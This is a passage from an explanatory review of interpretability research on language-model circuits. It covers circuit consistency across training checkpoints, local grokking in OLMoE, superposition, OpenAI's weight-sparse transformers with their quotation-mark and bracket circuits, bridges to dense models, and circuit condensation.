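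A circuit can grow as it performs more functions, even if each of its parts becomes more compact. Circuit sizes at different checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the circuits produce the same behaviour at the same level of performance.

### How the measure changes the answer

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured whether a model uses the same components for different examples of a task. For each prompt, they defined the circuit as the 10% of components with the highest scores, which fixes its size in advance. They then calculated what share of the circuit was made up of components that appeared in the circuits for at least 95% of prompts.

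By this measure, circuits in OLMo-2-1B became less consistent as training went on. The share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67% depending on the task, and most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. From then until the end of the main training stage, at about 4 trillion tokens, it was 19–26% on the task with John and Mary and 0–19% on the others.

The early consistency is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on most of these tasks was still close to chance. The same few components may have dominated whatever the prompt was. The results are clearest on the John and Mary task, where, from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, a larger circuit made from the top 30% of components was much more important than a random set of the same size. After a short final stage on selected data, the circuit's advantage over the random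 set shrank from 50–70% of the model's accuracy to 9–13%.

Whether circuits appear to grow or shrink as models get larger can depend on whether one counts their components or calculates their share of the model. Tigges and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had circuits with more nodes, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) concluded that circuits become sparser with scale, because its automated search kept 30.9% of the connections in Pythia-70M but only 2.8% in Pythia-1.4B. The two studies used different tasks and search methods, but their results would be compatible even if they had used the same ones, since a circuit can have more components and still be a smaller share of a larger model. For example, a circuit that keeps 3% of 100,000 connections has 3,000, ten times as many as one that keeps 30% of 1,000.

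*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) finds that the relationship between size, sparsity and fidelity to the original model's behaviour differs across model families.

The choice of checkpoints matters too. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many checkpoints with one shared set of features. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features seemed to peak early in training and then fade. When the researchers fitted a new crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. When they kept the original crosscoder and only removed those checkpoints from its curves, 25.4% still seemed to fade. The pattern therefore came from fitting the features to nearly untrained checkpoints, and a researcher could easily have mistaken it for the model discarding early structure.

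### Grokking one group of data at a time

Even if circuits don't reliably shrink, language models might still generalise long after fitting their data. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for this delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a model with 7 billion weights. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains many small networks (experts) and sends each token to only a few of them.

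The researchers used ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they lightly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, programming, common sense and science. They grouped the training texts by when the model memorised them and the benchmark questions by when its answers became reliably correct, then paired groups with similar content.

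In the mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, benchmark accuracy jumped after the training loss had levelled off. The delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later. They call this local grokking because different groups of data go through it at different times.

However, "memorised" has an unusual meaning here. The model sees most of its training texts only about once, and its loss on a text can become low before it has seen that text. The researchers acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have counted it as generalisation. A low loss therefore doesn't show that the model had a memorising solution.

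Sorting the benchmark questions by when the model learned them also produces part of the result by itself. If a model learns to answer 100 more questions at each of ten checkpoints, its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but accuracy on each group of questions jumps suddenly. Li and colleagues also concentrated on questions that the model eventually got right. Sorting doesn't guarantee that the jump comes after the training loss has settled, so the delay may still be real. Pairing the groups at random would help show whether the delay has anything to do with the related training texts.

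They also examined which experts the model used. For each text, they listed the main experts in every layer and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into another's. For example, turning experts 3, 1, 5 in one layer and 9, 1 in the next into 3, 5 and 9, 2 takes two changes: deleting expert 1 from the first layer and replacing expert 1 with expert 2 in the next. After memorisation, this distance fell on average, as similar texts came to share more of their computation. It fell most steeply in the early layers but rose in the last layer.

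The distance correlated with benchmark accuracy at between −0.93 and −0.98, much more strongly than the training loss did. But the researchers used only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun to rise steadily, and they may have used very few. Their rank correlations for mathematics are exactly what four checkpoints with one tie would produce, and almost any two quantities that change steadily will correlate strongly over four points.

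Sharing experts also doesn't imply a smaller circuit, since many texts could share the same large set. The sharing may well be a sign of generalisation, but it isn't evidence of increasing sparsity.

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) takes a more direct approach by applying the training set-up of grokking experiments to language models. It reports that models need a critical amount of data to move beyond memorisation, and that larger models need more. This suggests that language models can grok under suitable conditions, which ordinary pretraining doesn't usually provide.

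### Why the toy result may not carry over

A network for modular addition has one job, so a weight that doesn't help with addition is of no use to it. A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. A weight that no longer helps with grammar may survive weight decay because it helps with arithmetic. (The 48-layer arithmetic network doesn't settle the matter, because it was large but still learned only a few small tables.)

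Li and Subramani measured how much tasks share in five finished models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. They compared circuits made of attention heads and whole layers of neurons with circuits made of individual neurons:

| Measurement | Heads and layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of a prompt's circuit that recurs in at least half of prompts | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

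The circuits of heads and layers were consistent, but removing the circuit for an unrelated task hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The circuits of individual neurons were much more clearly specific to their tasks, but they varied from prompt to prompt. The toy networks have a small set of parts that a task always uses and other tasks don't, and the researchers found no such set in either case.

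The circuits also depended on how Li and Subramani scored the components. Overlap is the number of components two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. When they used two different scoring methods on the same task, the overlap was only 0.23 for heads and layers, compared with 0.56 when they used one method on two different tasks. A change in circuit size between two checkpoints would have to be quite large to be distinguishable from such differences.

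Pretraining also repeats its data much less. Nanda and colleagues trained their addition network on the same few thousand pairs for 40,000 epochs, which gave it time to memorise them and then remove what it had memorised. A language model that sees most texts about once has less chance to do either. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation disappeared on their other tasks when every step used fresh examples. Much of what a language model learns also has no short rule that could replace memorisation. A minor politician's birthplace, for example, doesn't follow from anything else in the text, so the model has to store it.

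A third obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature has its own direction:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect feature A by taking neuron 1's value as input and applying ReLU. The input is 1 when A is present and −0.5 when only B or C is, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. The same method works for B and C with suitable weights. It is reliable as long as the features rarely occur together. Giving each feature its own neuron would look clearer, but the network could then represent only two features. A network that has to represent many features may therefore do better if it doesn't concentrate each one on its own neurons.

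A different basis can help with this, as it does in modular addition. Li and Subramani built circuits from sparse autoencoder units in Gemma-2-2B that averaged 226 units, compared with 2,242 neurons in the neuron circuits. The autoencoder circuits were about as necessary and as specific to their tasks as the neuron circuits, but only slightly more consistent from prompt to prompt.

### Forcing most weights to zero

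In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers to predict Python code. They enforced sparsity during training instead of waiting to see whether it would emerge.

After each training step, the researchers keep the weights with the largest magnitudes in each matrix and set the rest to zero. If the limit is two and a matrix contains 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, they keep 0.9 and −0.7. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes its magnitude larger than that of a kept weight. The limit starts at the full number of weights and falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also set three-quarters of the activations to zero at each point in the network where they measure them.

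The limit matters because a neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others. The researchers can also widen the network without adding nonzero weights, which provides more neurons to represent concepts and reduces the need for superposition.

To measure the result, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they found a circuit as follows:

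1. Attach an on-off switch to every node, meaning each neuron, each attention channel and each point where a layer reads from or writes to the signals passing between layers.
2. Replace the activation of every switched-off node with its average over the training data.
3. Train the switches, but not the model's weights, to lower the task loss and the number of active nodes together.
4. Adjust the number of active nodes until the loss is exactly at the target, usually 0.15. (If the loss is equal for all examples, this means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.)
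5. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model with similar pretraining loss. Removing these circuits severely damaged the sparse model's performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

However, counting connections somewhat favours the sparse model. If ten neurons can each read from ten signals, a dense network has 100 connections, because almost none of its weights are zero. A network with only one nonzero weight in ten has about ten. The sixteenfold difference therefore doesn't mean that the dense model needs 16 times as many neurons. The sparse model still has to do the task with far fewer connections, which makes them easier to trace.

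### A circuit with nine connections

One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and its main parts are two neurons in the first layer and one attention head several layers later:

1. One neuron switches on for any opening quotation mark, single or double.
2. The other neuron is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
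3. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
4. It copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text. A positive value makes the model choose a double mark, and a negative value makes it choose a single one.

The researchers describe the head as looking for quotation marks whatever the current token is. They tested this by fixing the part that determines what the head looks for at a constant value over all the training data. The loss rose by 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per token, compared with 14.7 × 10⁻⁵ when they removed the head's output entirely. The description therefore seems mostly right, but it leaves out something the head does elsewhere in the data.

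The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. It is isolated enough that someone might find it without knowing the task in advance. A second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, would be harder to find this way. Its main parts have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out further parts with another 1,217.

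The second circuit is better evidence that the researchers understood the algorithm, because they used the circuit to predict failures. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. A nested list with two open brackets among 20 tokens gives an average of 0.1. After 200 tokens, the average is only 0.01, which may be below the threshold.

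The model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, even before pruning. The researchers could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting extra opening brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This could mean they use a similar method, though long lists may just be difficult for any small model.

The sixteenfold figure covers all 20 tasks, but the researchers worked through only three by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple, and they only partly understood the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

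### What the sparsity costs

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks. The researchers think they are unlikely ever to make such models as efficient as dense ones.

With the total number of weights fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss, so the model is less capable. Making the network wider reduces both circuit size and loss, but the researchers haven't managed to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits clear.

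These experiments are good evidence that imposing sparsity on the weights makes circuits for simple tasks easier to isolate. They don't test whether such sparsity emerges late in ordinary training, because the researchers set the number of nonzero weights themselves. In a side result, training on more tokens lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. This is a direct reason to doubt that more training always gives clearer circuits, although it compares runs of different lengths rather than checkpoints of one run.

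### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already use. To try to do this, the OpenAI researchers train a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. There is a bridge before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. Each bridge translates in either direction by multiplying the activations by a matrix of weights, and in one direction it then keeps only the largest results.

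Accurate translation alone wouldn't ensure that the two models compute things in the same way, so training also uses mixed runs. Each run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and training rewards outputs that match the dense model's. The researchers would ideally test every mixture of sparse and dense layers, but a model with eight such layers has 256 mixtures, so they use only those that switch once.

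They tried this on two tasks with four-layer models. In the first, they changed a signal for quotation mark type in the sparse model from double to single and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's answer moved in the right direction, but less steeply.

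So the dense model has an internal direction that corresponds to the type of quotation mark, and the bridge can find it. This doesn't show that the dense model uses the same nine connections. The researchers also picked the signals by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

### Later work on imposed sparsity

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* builds directly on the OpenAI models to explain single weights. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models passed its checks, a far larger fraction than in the dense models. Only nonzero weights should count in this comparison, because zero weights are trivial to explain and a model with 999 zeros in every 1,000 weights would score almost perfectly if they were included.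 The paper also notes that one weight can belong to many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation that holds on one kind of text may be incomplete on another.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) takes a finished language model, rather than training a sparse one from the start, and trains it further so that the circuit for one chosen behaviour shrinks while the outputs stay close to the original model's. The typical circuit ended with 38 connections for the John and Mary task, 98 for induction, 234 for matching verbs to subjects and 497 for completing a function's documentation. Circuits from repeated runs overlapped far more than expected by chance.

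Shrinking the circuit reduced performance on harder versions of the John and Mary prompts in three of the four model families, which did not show up in the study's check on general text. The condensed circuit also describes the model after the extra training, so it doesn't establish that the original model used the same connections.
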